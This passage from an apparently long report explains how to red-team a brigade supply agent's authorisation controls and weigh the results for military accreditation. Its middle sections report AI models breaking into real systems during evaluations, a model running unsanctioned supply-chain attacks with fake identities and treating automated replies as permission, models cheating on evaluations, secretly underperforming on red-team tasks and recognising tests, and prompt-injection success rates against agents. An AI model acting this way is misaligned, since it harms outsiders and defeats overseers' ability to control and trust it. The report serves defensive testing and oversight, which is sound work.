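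A sensible order is to run scripted calls against all the controls first, then switch back to the real model for the faults found and for every step that involves a person's judgement.

### The test matrix

Pairing each of the seven properties that the controls must guarantee with each of the four attackers gives 28 combinations. For each combination, the team and the owner agree in advance what observation would count as a failure, so that neither can reinterpret an awkward result later. The table lists these observations for the supply agent.

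| Property | Outsider who controls text | Low-privilege user | Compromised tool or sub-agent | Misbehaving model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The software checks every call | The agent reads a delivery note, and a transfer runs with no authorisation decision | An auditor's request reaches the transfer tool with no decision | The lookup tool changes the stock database directly | Any call the model proposes runs with no decision |
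| The requester's rights bound the action | A note leads to a transfer that the clerk in the session had no right to make | A clerk moves another battalion's stock | A sub-agent working for an auditor submits a transfer | The model names a different requester and the software believes it |
| Delegated rights never grow | A note leads the agent to give a sub-agent rights outside the clerk's task | A clerk's request gives a sub-agent rights over the whole brigade's stock | A sub-agent with lookup rights cancels a transfer | The model asks for a wider credential and receives it |
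| Approval covers only the exact action approved | A stock record changes after approval, and a larger transfer runs | A clerk edits an approved request and the approval still works | The transfer tool raises the quantity and the database accepts it | One approval serves for two transfers |
| Revocation takes effect | A clerk cancels a task, and a note the agent reads later revives it with the old credential | A clerk loses her access, and her waiting request still runs | A sub-agent's withdrawn credential still works | The model repeats a call after the right has ended, and it runs |
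| Refusal is the default | An unreadable record makes the check fail, and the transfer runs | The register has no role for the user, and the request goes through | A service returns no answer, and the software treats this as consent | A call with a missing value runs |
| The log identifies the real requester | The log attributes the note's instruction to the clerk | The log shows only the agent's service account | A sub-agent's call appears under another agent's name | The log takes the requester's name from the model's text |

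Testers should check the database, the credential service and the logs for evidence of each failure, since the agent's account may be wrong. For example, it can report that a transfer went through when the software refused it. If the team cannot test a cell, it records the reason so that an official does not mistake a blank for a pass.

An agent that refuses everything would pass most of the matrix, so the team also runs legitimate requests for each role, including a transfer just below the limit and one that an officer has properly approved.

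The Cloud Security Alliance suggests variations in which roles change during the test. In one, the tester temporarily gives an agent a higher role, then has it attempt that role's actions after the role has ended. In another, the tester moves the agent through several roles to check whether it keeps rights from earlier ones. In the brigade, a supply sergeant might stand in for the logistics officer over a weekend, submit a $30,000 transfer as a sergeant and approve it as the acting officer. Each step may be permitted, so the owner has to decide beforehand whether one person may submit and approve the same transfer.

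### Rules of engagement

The rules of engagement authorise the team to carry out attacks based on the threat model. They specify which systems, accounts and methods the team may use, when it may test and what data it may see. They also name the people who can stop the test at any time and list the events that must stop it, such as a call leaving the test network, a change to a real stock record or signs of a genuine intruder.

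If a test involves officers' judgement, the team could warn them that it will take place during the month, or a commander could consent on their behalf and keep the dates secret. The report has to state which arrangement applied, because an approver who expects an attack will probably read more carefully than usual.

If the red team uses AI agents of its own, the rules must also state which models they run on, what those models may access, and who has approved switching off the safeguards that normally stop them from attacking computers. After one of Meta's models broke into another organisation's systems during a test in 2026, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) raised questions in a letter about how the company authorises reduced safeguards. In a defence test, the agreement should name the person who approved switching off the safeguards before anyone does so.

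### A representative environment

The test environment has to resemble the brigade's in the ways that affect authorisation, so that a control that holds in the test should also hold in service.

The test register of roles can use invented people, but it should reproduce the real pattern of rights, including irregularities such as a clerk attached to two battalions, a sergeant who covers for an officer on leave, or an account whose owner left last year. If the register had only one person per role, testers would miss faults that depend on these irregularities.

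The test data should be as untidy as real stock records, which contain free-text notes, near-identical item names and mistakes, all of which the agent reads. Copying real records onto a less protected network might expose classified information, so the team will often have to generate records instead. The team should compare a sample of the generated records with real ones, preferably with help from a supply clerk.

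A deployed brigade will lose its connection from time to time. Testers can cut the link to the rights service before a call, during one and while an approval is waiting, then restore it and watch what happens to the queue. A transfer queued offline might still run on rights that someone withdrew in the meantime. The testers judge the result against the behaviour the owner has chosen for a lost link.

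The supply agent also exchanges messages with other systems, such as a divisional depot's. A simple stand-in is easy to build, but if it accepts every message, the test cannot show whether the real depot would refuse a forged one. Where no faithful copy is available, the depot's behaviour is listed as another assumption. Before the test ends, someone should also compare the test setup's rules, account rights, network routes and software versions with those of the real installation, because any difference could invalidate a result.

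### Containment and the accidents of 2026

The more realistic a test environment is, the more harm a leak from it can do. In the summer of 2026, several organisations found that AI models under test had attacked real computer systems. Those tests measured the models' hacking ability with safeguards deliberately reduced, and were unrelated to accreditation. But a red team that runs AI agents on a copy of a military network faces the same containment problem.

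On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained access to the systems of three organisations. The prompts had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which provided the test environment, had left the connection open. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which this had led to a break-in. It acknowledged that checking the connections beforehand or watching the logs live could have revealed the problem sooner. It stopped its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day its review began, and notified the three organisations four days later. The two it reached had not noticed anything.

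That account was incomplete. Anthropic later found that its search had missed a set of transcripts, and reported a fourth incident, from January, which brought the total to seven runs. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious. The company also withdrew its earlier explanation that the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated, which had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. Further experiments suggested that the models had explained away evidence that they were on the real internet and had been willing to risk harm to finish the task. Anthropic still thinks that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. It has agreed to an independent investigation by METR.

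Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* adds that in one scenario its engineers gave a fictional company a name that matched a real web domain, which their background check had missed. Most runs stayed inside the simulated network. Irregular says the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. That rate is consistent with Anthropic's original count of about one in 23,500. The two companies differ on the cause. Irregular traces the issue to a single scenario, while Anthropic's first three incidents came from three different ones. Anthropic's account suggests that the open connection mattered more than the name, since a better name would have prevented only some of the attacks.

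The same fault affected other clients. In early August, Meta confirmed to Fortune (2026) that one of its models had exploited a vulnerability after Irregular inadvertently gave it internet access. In a statement to Reuters carried by The News, Irregular called this the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed. CyberScoop reports that Irregular's tests also involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A defence organisation that rents a shared test range should therefore require the operator to tell every customer as soon as one finds a leak.

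AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access. It ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models, and in 10 of the runs it found a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35. These proportions are a poor measure of how often each model would misbehave, because most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. AISI has found no resulting harm, which it attributes partly to alert people outside the institute.

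A mistake in some of AISI's prompts led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the intended scope. This doesn't fully explain what happened, since some agents with correct instructions also went beyond that scope. AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and had no monitoring designed to follow the test as it ran. The activity began on 25 July, and general security monitoring caught it on 28 July. Staff stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert.

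The barrier between the agents and AISI's other systems held throughout, but outsiders were exposed. A test range that protects only its owner would leave outsiders exposed in the same way. According to Irregular, few tools exist to protect third parties from an attacker of this kind inside an organisation.

All three organisations have since changed their practice. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out what it now asks of anyone who tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards:

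- Block internet access by default, and verify this before every evaluation.
- Have the model look for ways out of the environment first, under close supervision and preferably inside a second sealed environment.
- Confirm that the task can be solved, because agents often look for other routes when it cannot.
- State the permitted targets, actions and network limits in every prompt, as instructions and not as descriptions of the environment.
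- Monitor each run live, and end it if the model leaves the agreed scope.

The advice on wording follows from the accidents. If a model is told only that there is no internet and then finds a connection, it has no instruction about what to do next, whereas an instruction not to use the internet would still apply.

AISI is introducing live monitoring, finer network controls and extra checks that tasks are solvable, and will require a justification each time it allows internet access. Irregular plans to agree each set-up with its clients in writing and to recheck its environments before every run, since someone can register a matching domain at any time. Irregular maintains that some tests need controlled internet access because real attackers use the internet. That is a reasonable argument for tests of hacking ability, but a test of the supply agent's controls would gain little from a connection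 because the agent works on a closed network.

Live monitoring should be based on the model's actions. When Anthropic tested its new monitors on the incidents, those that block actions live caught them reliably. A monitor that examined the model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated.

### Execution and evidence

The team begins with legitimate requests, to confirm that the environment works and to record normal operation. It then works through the matrix, resetting the database, the agent's memory and all credentials before each attack so that one run cannot affect the next. The developers leave the system unchanged during testing, because if they repaired faults as the testers found them, the final report would combine results from different versions of the system. If the agent is already in use, the team reports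 any serious finding to the owner and the accrediting official the same day.

For each attempt, the team records the versions of the model, software and rules, whose session it ran in, the call as the software received it, and the decision. It also copies the relevant database entries before and after. The team cannot rely on the agent's log alone, because the log is also being tested. An independent record of network traffic lets the testers check whether every call appears in the log under the right name.

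The team also needs a complete list of its runs and the network access each one had, as Anthropic's missed transcripts show. Without that list, a later search for a leak may cover only the runs someone remembered to include.

Penetration tests also make defenders' work harder because they deliberately fill logs with suspicious activity. Irregular found that existing monitors flag most of the attacks a test permits, which makes the few forbidden ones hard to find. Giving each planned attack an identifier and a time would help the brigade's defenders distinguish the test from a real intrusion.

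### Clean-up, report and retest

Clean-up is easier if the testers record each account, credential, rule change, piece of planted text and agent memory entry as they make it. Planted text needs special attention, because a forgotten note in a stock record could mislead the agent months later. The team revokes each credential and then tries to use it, which also repeats the test of revocation. If anything has reached an outside system, that system's operator has to help, as GitHub did when AISI removed what its agents had left there.

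The report organises failures by property and attacker, and gives the starting conditions, what the team observed, the likely cause and a proposed repair for each. It also lists the combinations of property and attacker that the team did not test, the assumptions about systems outside the boundary, and any harmful calls that the rules permitted. Exact attack texts belong in a restricted annex, since most readers need to know which control failed but not how to repeat the attack.

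After the developers fix the faults, the testers repeat the original attacks and then vary them. Suppose the transfer tool now compares the clerk's unit with the unit on the transfer. The testers would try the same request through a sub-agent and through the tool that cancels transfers, which may have the same fault. They would also check that a clerk who properly serves two battalions can still work for both.

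The developers can add the scripts from the assumed-compromise tests to their own automated tests. If the vendor replaces only the model, the results of the assumed-compromise tests should still hold. The end-to-end tests need repeating, though, because the new model may respond differently to planted text and write different explanations for the officers who approve its transfers.

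## What a test result can and cannot show

After testing the supply agent, the brigade's red team reports two results. A script posing as a clerk moved another battalion's stock, which proves that a control is broken. The team also gave the real model 60 delivery notes containing planted text, and none made it propose a forbidden transfer. This doesn't prove that the model is safe, and working out how much it does prove takes some arithmetic.

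### Counterexamples and rates

The brigade needs its software to keep every action within the requester's rights, so a single transfer that breaks this rule refutes the claim that the control works. If the software had refused 999 such transfers before allowing one, the team would still report the control as broken rather than 99.9 per cent effective, because an attacker can look for the sequence that worked and repeat it. Some faults appear only occasionally, such as the one that lets two simultaneous transfers exceed the daily limit. These still break the rule, though an attacker may need more attempts to exploit them.

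When software enforces an authorisation rule, passing a test is weaker evidence than failing one. The software usually gives the same answer to the same call, so sending a forbidden call 300 times shows little more than sending it once. The team learns more from 300 calls that differ in role, unit, timing and route. Even then, the result covers only the kinds of call the team tried, unless someone has also proved that the rule holds for every kind.

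When protection depends on the model, the test result is a rate, because the same delivery note may mislead the model on one run and not on the next. Allahbakhsh and colleagues point out that evidence that an AI system has been penetrated may be probabilistic, whereas a conventional tester would show one chain of steps that works. They want reports to state how often the attack succeeded, or under what conditions others can reproduce it. Tests of human approval also produce rates, because an officer who rejects nine altered requests may approve the tenth.

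### The arithmetic of a clean series

Let p be the probability that one attempt misleads the model. If the attempts are independent and p is the same for each, the probability that n attempts all fail is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

The 95 per cent upper limit is the value of p at which a clean series would have only a 5 per cent chance of occurring. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

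The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so for large n the limit is about 3/n.

| Attempts, all unsuccessful | 95 per cent upper limit on p |
|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The team's 60 clean notes are therefore compatible with planted text misleading the model almost one time in 20. The limit means that if p were above 4.9 per cent, 60 clean notes in a row would have been a surprising result. It does not mean that p has a 95 per cent chance of being below 4.9 per cent, because that chance would also depend on what the official had reason to believe before the test.

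An attacker does a different sum. Suppose p is 1 per cent, a rate that even 300 clean attempts only just rule out. The probability of at least one success in 200 attempts is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87 per cent.

A dishonest supplier who plants text in every delivery note could make 200 attempts in a few weeks at almost no cost, and only one needs to succeed. The software can't easily limit the number of attempts, because when the model doesn't act on the planted text, there is no refused call and the note looks like any other.

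### How both sums mislead

Both calculations assume independent attempts, but testers often reuse their material. Suppose one wording in 20 always misleads the model and the other 19 never do, so that p averages 5 per cent. If the testers use 60 different wordings, all 60 notes will fail only about 5 per cent of the time. If they use six wordings ten times each, all 60 will fail 74 per cent of the time. In effect the team has then made six attempts, for which the upper limit on p is 39 per cent. This is an extreme case, since most wordings work sometimes. Even so, a report should give the number of distinct attacks as well as the number of runs.

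Failures can also be related, as most of the 19 unsanctioned actions in AISI's July test were, and counting each one separately would then overstate the failure rate.

If an attacker's attempts depend on one another, the chance of success can be lower or higher than 87 per cent. An attacker who repeats one bad wording 200 times may have almost no chance, but learning from each failure may raise the chance well above 87 per cent.

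More data cannot correct for an attacker who adapts. The formula treats each attempt as a random draw from a fixed collection of attacks, and the 60 notes sample only the attacks the testers thought of. Even a long series of failed attacks therefore puts no upper limit on the success rate of an attack that nobody on the team would have written.

### Attacks written for the target

An early experiment shows how large this effect can be. In January 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests AI models, published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. The report describes tests of an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then among the best models at resisting planted text. CAISI used AgentDojo, an open-source test in which an agent does simulated office, travel, messaging and banking tasks and comes across malicious instructions along the way.

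The strongest existing attack succeeded 11 per cent of the time. CAISI and AISI then used some of the office tasks to write new attacks for this particular model, and tried them on office tasks they had set aside. The strongest new attack succeeded 81 per cent of the time. Because the testers had not used the set-aside tasks to write the attacks, they could be fairly sure that the attacks didn't just exploit quirks of a few examples. The attacks also worked in the other three settings, so an attacker may not need to know the target's surroundings in detail. An official who had seen only the 11 per cent result would have thought the same agent fairly resistant.

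CAISI also tested the effect of repeating an attack, using five malicious tasks that ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing a user's files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate rose from 57 per cent with one attempt at each task to 80 per cent with 25. If each attempt had independently had a 57 per cent chance of success, at least one of 25 would almost always have succeeded, since the chance of 25 failures is less than one in a billion. The actual rise was much smaller, which suggests that the attack failed repeatedly in some tasks or situations and succeeded immediately in others.

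CAISI recommends looking at each task separately because a single average across tasks is uninformative. The agent often ran a malicious script, which could give an attacker a foothold for almost anything else. It rarely carried out the large data theft, but that would do so much harm that even a low rate is worrying. For the supply agent, an average that combined ordering the wrong part number with sending fuel to the wrong battalion would be equally uninformative.

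The model in that experiment is long out of date, so its rates don't show how a current agent would perform. About a year later, CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reached a similar conclusion from a much larger test of models that were then current. It described a public contest, run by the security company Gray Swan, in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. Every model failed at least once, but the number of successful attacks differed sharply between models, and the more capable models were not consistently more resistant. An owner therefore cannot assume that a model chosen for its general ability will also resist attacks.

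The analysis also found families of attacks that often worked across several models and scenarios. Attacks that had beaten the more resistant models were particularly likely to work on the less resistant ones, but the reverse did not hold. A red team could therefore collect attacks that have beaten the most resistant models available. Withstanding attacks devised for weaker models is little evidence that an agent is secure.

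The contest supports the planning assumption that enough people with enough time will get a model to propose a forbidden call. It does not give a failure rate for the brigade's agent, because participants chose their own attacks and could try as often as they liked.

Testers who stop too early can also mistake exploitable flaws in conventional software for harmless ones. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI at first thought that the product's other protections made them impossible to exploit. It then combined them with planted text in an attack that worked about half the time. The attack could have let someone take control of the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in.

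### Testers with last season's tools

An adversary may also have better tools than the testers. AISI built a simulated company network named Zero Energy, with strong defences and no deliberate way in, and let AI models attack it. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while the newer GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network's research section in every run they completed. GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours and $168 worth of computing. A red team that used only Sol would have accurately reported that the network withstood every attack, even though newer models could take over part of it.

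Officials can overinterpret a failed test as easily as a pass. The range differs from a military network in ways that made the attack easier. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and some of Windows' own protections, nobody was defending the network, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation.

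The experiment also shows that the results of scripted tests may only partly apply after a change of model. The software will still refuse the calls that the team tried, but a more capable model may find a forbidden call that the testers did not think to include.

### Attacks that nobody requested

In the cases so far, someone had to mislead the model. But AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, published on 28 September 2026, describes Astra attacking targets that nobody had asked it to attack. AISI had asked it to complete a hacking exercise in which other language models simulated everything it interacted with, and no action reached a real system. AISI also turned off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which are filters designed to block such activity, to measure what Astra would attempt without them.

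In 29.2 per cent of runs, GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack on out-of-scope targets, putting malicious code into software that other people would install. The figure was 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra also invented identities to deceive developers and posted comments from fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews. When AISI rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack.

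Astra often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. This is a good reason for the supply agent's software to rely only on the stored approval, not on the model's belief that it has one.

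Astra's result has three implications for controls outside the model. A model may propose forbidden calls even with no attacker present, so an agent on a closed network needs these controls too. Telling the model what is out of scope does not reliably keep it in scope. The two newer models proposed forbidden calls at higher rates than GPT-5.5, so an owner cannot assume that an upgrade will make such proposals rarer.

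The 29.2 per cent rate does not predict how often the supply agent will misbehave, because AISI gave the model a hacking task and most agents have nothing of the kind to do. The rate is also for Astra without its filters, so it does not show how often they would have stopped an attack. Nor does the experiment show that external controls work, because it did not include a real authorisation control. AISI thinks that sandboxing and monitoring may be needed as well as OpenAI's safeguards, but that both could become less reliable as models get better at escaping sandboxes and harder to oversee.

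OpenAI's own measurements rank the two models the other way round. It says Astra is better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope, and that Astra received roughly half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour in a simulation based on more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this claim, but both rankings could be correct, since coding for colleagues and solving a hacking challenge are different tasks. Even for one model, the rate depends on what testers count. In July, AISI found that every model it tested sometimes cheated in its cyber evaluations by taking an action that was out of scope or explicitly prohibited. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) puts Sol's cheating rate at 12.6 per cent, twice its rate for completed supply-chain attacks. None of these figures covers moving stock between battalions, which is the behaviour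 the brigade would need to measure.

### Models that recognise a test

AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation of the Astra result, because the model may have behaved differently after noticing signs that its surroundings were simulated. A model might attack more freely if it treats the targets as fictional, or behave better if it treats the exercise as a test.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners in the five-nation guidance warn that agents may behave differently during evaluation. Designers optimise agents to do well on important tests, which can lead the agents to adapt to situations that resemble tests, even when nobody is testing them. The agencies add that some AI systems have hidden their capabilities, and that an agent might conceal a vulnerability it discovers.

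Disguising a test is hard. In April 2026, AISI put an open-source agent in a sandbox and took steps to hide where it was. The agent still identified AISI by name, inferred the identity of one of its human operators, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

A clean series is weaker evidence if the model recognises the test. Suppose it does so in 45 of the 60 runs and always behaves well when it does. Only the other 15 runs give information about its ordinary behaviour, so the upper limit on its failure rate rises from 4.9 to 18 per cent. If the model recognises every run as a test, the series provides no upper limit. The testers will not know how many runs to discard, since a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

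A team can reduce the problem by removing obvious clues, such as invented names that appear nowhere else, and by comparing runs with and without the remaining ones. If the failure rate changes when the testers add a clue, the model's behaviour evidently depends on it, but if the rate stays the same, the model may have been relying on other clues. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, has advised NIST to speed up work on methods for dealing with evaluation awareness, so a brigade's red team cannot expect to solve this problem alone.

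A script that stands in for the model avoids the difficulty, because it emits the forbidden call whether or not anyone is watching.

Testers who use their own AI agents have a related problem. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks*, reported that Astra had underperformed on safety research tasks such as red-teaming without making this apparent, and that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. If an agent openly refuses an attack, the red team knows that a person must carry it out, but a half-hearted attempt looks in the records like an attack that the control defeated. The team can check for this by giving the agent a copy of the target with known faults, though an agent that recognises the exercise might try harder there than in the real test.

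### How far immature methods undermine the results

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that many methods for evaluating agent security are sensitive to small changes in wording, vary with the scenario, and only partly capture real conditions. They conclude that these gaps make it "nearly impossible" to reliably validate agent security and system architectures.

The CAISI experiments support the agencies' criticisms as they apply to the model, since changing the attack wording raised the success rate from 11 to 81 per cent. The agencies' conclusion seems too broad for authorisation controls. The wording of a delivery note does not affect whether the transfer service accepts a clerk's call on behalf of another battalion. A tester can send the call, check the stock database and get a result that another tester can reproduce. The agencies' case is stronger for whole architectures,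 where a fault may lie in how a dozen individually sound components interact, and no team can try every combination.

They advise organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly until the methods mature, and to put resilience, reversibility and risk containment ahead of efficiency. An official can apply this to a test report by disregarding anything in it that depends on the model behaving well.

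### What remains without trust in the model

If the official assumes that the supply agent's model will propose the most harmful calls it can, at the worst moment, only some of the red team's results remain useful.

| Result of the test | Its value if the model may do anything |
|---|---|
| A script moved another battalion's stock | Unchanged, because the control is broken |
| The software refused every scripted transfer above the limit | Unchanged for the calls the team tried |
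| A proof shows that the policy enforces the daily limit | Unchanged, if the software passes the right facts to the policy |
| The model proposed a forbidden transfer and the software refused it | Good evidence about the software, none about the model |
| Planted text in 60 notes led to no forbidden proposal | None |
| Officers rejected every altered request | Reduced, because the model might write more persuasive explanations |

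The official can also calculate the worst that such a model could do while every control works. Suppose 40 people in the brigade may submit transfers, each with a daily limit of $10,000 without approval. A hostile model that was active in all their sessions could order unneeded goods worth

40 × $10,000 = $400,000

a day before any officer had to approve anything. This figure holds for any model, any planted text and any number of attempts, which no measured rate can offer.

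The exercise can also expose gaps in the rules. The agent can cancel transfers as well as make them, but the value limit applies only to making them. A hostile model could therefore cancel every delivery its users are entitled to cancel, including fuel the brigade needs tomorrow. The owner could require approval for large cancellations, or keep cancelled orders recoverable for an hour.

One objection is that this standard is far too strict. Armies trust supply sergeants with more than $10,000 worth of goods without assuming that each will steal the maximum every day. If the standard were applied consistently, agents would have so few rights that they would hardly be useful.

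The comparison with people is weaker than it looks. Forty sergeants are unlikely to go wrong together, but 40 sessions of the same agent could, because they share a model. The CAISI experiments also suggest that wording that works against an agent in one setting often works in others. Sergeants, moreover, are accountable for what they do. Still, the objection is right that the worst case should not be the only number in the report. Good behaviour by the model is a reason to expect losses far below $400,000, and a measured rate, with its limits stated, helps readers judge how far below. The rate matters most for harmful calls that the rules permit, since the controls will not stop those, but a good rate does not fix a broken unit check.

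### The danger of a clean report

Some critics might argue that a test that finds nothing is worse for an official than no test at all. A test covers a small part of what an attacker could do, but the official would take a report with no findings as certification that the agent is secure. The official would then give the agent more freedom than if it had not been tested, putting the brigade at greater risk.

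The usual reply is that, without a test, an official would rely on the vendor's assurances and a persuasive demonstration, which are both worse evidence. Many tests also find faults, and repairing them makes the agent safer, however people later interpret the report.

This reply is convincing only if the test was a good one and the official can tell. Take again an official who starts from even odds that the agent has a serious authorisation fault. A clean report from testers who find such faults 70 per cent of the time lowers the probability to 23 per cent, but one from testers who find them only 10 per cent of the time lowers it only to

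(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5) ≈ 47 per cent.

A weak test does harm only if readers mistake it for a strong one, which can happen because both reports contain the words "no failures found".

The share of planted faults that the team finds gives a rough idea of how good the test is at finding faults, although planted faults may be easier to find than real ones. A result is also easier to interpret when it states what was tested. "Six wordings, ten runs each, over two weeks, produced no forbidden proposal from this version of the model" shows readers how little the test covered, whereas "The model resisted all attacks" invites misplaced confidence.

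Even careful wording may not help if the official uses evidence about the model to justify removing a safeguard outside it. Suppose the brigade stops requiring an officer's approval for large transfers because planted text failed 60 times. It has then removed a control even though planted text could still succeed up to 4.9 per cent of the time, or 39 per cent if the testers used only six wordings. In that case the critics are right, and the brigade would have been safer without the test.

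## How test evidence enters the accreditation decision

The brigade's red team has finished its report on the supply agent. The report now joins the security plan, scan results, the vendor's documents and the assessor's findings in the body of evidence that the accrediting official uses to make the decision. DoD did not have agents in mind when it wrote the rules for assembling this evidence, so someone has to work out where a test of an agent's authorisation controls belongs.

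### Separate routes for the infrastructure and the model

DoD's July 2025 tailoring guide divides an AI system into a model, which consists of an algorithm and a data set, and an infrastructure layer, which hosts the model and supplies its computing power, storage, network connections and security monitoring.

1. The system owner takes the infrastructure layer through the whole Risk Management Framework, because it needs an accreditation.
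2. Meanwhile, the developers take the model through a shorter procedure called Assess Only, which DoD uses for technology below the level of a complete system. The model receives no accreditation of its own. Instead, the procedure produces evidence, such as scan results, test results, purchasing documents and records of changes.
3. The cybersecurity team adds this evidence to the infrastructure layer's package.
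4. The assessor reviews the combined package.
5. The accrediting official makes the decision.

The route is much the same whether the model runs in a cloud, on the brigade's own server or in a weapon. Officials are not responsible for the model's performance, but DoD wants them to use performance figures when deciding about risk. The supply agent's 60 clean delivery notes would therefore enter the package as a measurement of the model. The script that moved another battalion's stock is evidence about a different part of the system, and it is less clear where that part belongs.

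### Which side the authorisation controls fall on

DoD does not directly cover the software that checks each transfer and holds the large ones for an officer, which is neither an algorithm with a data set nor simply a host for one. It comes closest when it describes the infrastructure layer as a security wrapper around the model and when it asks for scans of any application that supports the model's work. Both descriptions put the authorisation controls on the infrastructure side, where they go through the full process.

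A vendor that sells the model and the agent software as one product may offer the whole product for Assess Only. The assessor could then examine the server thoroughly, accept the evidence on the product, and never test whether the transfer tool checks the correct person's rights. To prevent this, the system owner should name the rules, the enforcement point, the credential service and the record of approvals in the security plan, and place them all inside the boundary of the system that needs accreditation.

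Appendix B of the guide, which suggests controls for the infrastructure layer and the model, could easily lead an assessor who follows it literally to look for an important control in the wrong place. Access enforcement and least privilege appear under both, but AC-6(10), which stops users without privileges from executing privileged functions, appears only under the model. That control is close to a rule against confused deputies, which a model cannot enforce and should not be trusted with. DoD describes the appendix as a starting point, so an assessor is free to look elsewhere.

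Because the stock database at the higher headquarters lies outside the boundary, DoD requires an interconnection security agreement describing how the two systems interact and under whose authority. The red team had to assume that the database refuses transfers the agent's software has not approved. The agreement is a good place for the headquarters to commit to this, but the database's behaviour will still need testing.

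### What DoD requires and what it only advises

DoD mixes advice with requirements from other policies, and a vendor or an owner in a hurry may confuse them.

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| Accreditation before the system operates | Required |
| Controls selected under CNSSI 1253 | Required |
| Results of the model's cybersecurity assessment in the package | Required |
| A written agreement for each connection to an outside system | Required |
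| A review of the controls at least once a year | Required |
| The controls suggested in Appendix B | Advised, for owners to choose from |
| Results of the model's wider testing in the package | Advised |
| A review of the system's outputs at each renewal | Advised |

Appendix B lists penetration testing (control CA-8) as a priority during development, for both the infrastructure layer and the model, but not during deployment or monitoring. It also omits the enhancements that call for an independent team and for red-team exercises. An owner could therefore follow all of the appendix's suggestions on penetration testing by having the vendor's staff attack an early version of the agent, before it had any real users.

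Binding rules may require a penetration test. CNSSI 1253, an instruction from the Committee on National Security Systems, assigns controls to systems by category, and DoD applies it to all its systems. The supply agent's owner therefore has to look up the agent's category in CNSSI 1253 itself. If the controls for that category include CA-8 (penetration testing), the owner must carry out the test or record the deviation in the security plan. An official who wants an independent test in any case would be wise to say so before the vendor signs a contract.

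DoD has separate rules for testing what it acquires. Developmental testing helps engineers find and correct faults, while operational testing checks whether ordinary users can carry out their mission with the system. In cyber testing, operational testers first look for weaknesses with the owner's cooperation, then imitate an adversary attacking the mission. The guide refers to these rules, and under it cybersecurity teams should use the test results when they assess a model. The rules suit a formal acquisition programme, but an agent that a clerk builds on an office portal in an afternoon is unlikely to go through either kind of test.

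DoD's instructions for Assess Only and its guidebook on developmental cyber testing are on sites that require a government access card. A vendor without a card has to ask the owner what evidence the official will expect.

### The new construct and the old steps

The Department of War (2025) announced on 24 September that it was implementing a Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, with phases for design, build, test, onboarding and operations. Breaking Defense's *DoD issues replacement for risk management framework* (2025) presented the construct as the end of the old framework.

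The department's own documents suggest more continuity. DoD's diagram *Cyber Security Risk Management Construct* assigns the existing framework's steps to the new phases, with assessment under the test phase and the accreditation decision under onboarding. DoD's *Cyber Security Risk Management Construct Strategic Tenets* includes better training for people who work with the existing framework, which would make little sense if they were about to stop using it. In *Outpaced*, a CSET policy brief on military software approvals published eleven months after the announcement, Carroll (2026) still treated the Risk Management Framework as the governing process and considered the construct too recent to judge. The brigade should therefore prepare for the existing framework's steps.

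The construct could help the red team. Its ten principles include threat-informed testing, according to MeriTalk's *DoD Unveils New Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct*, and an attack on the transfer software from the position of a dishonest clerk is a test of that kind. But the diagram places initial operating capability in the build phase, before the test phase. A unit could take this as permission to start using an agent and test it later. The rule that every system needs accreditation before it operates is a reason to reject that reading. If an official does allow early use, they should set the conditions as if the authorisation controls do not work, because nobody has yet attacked them.

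### Britain and Australia

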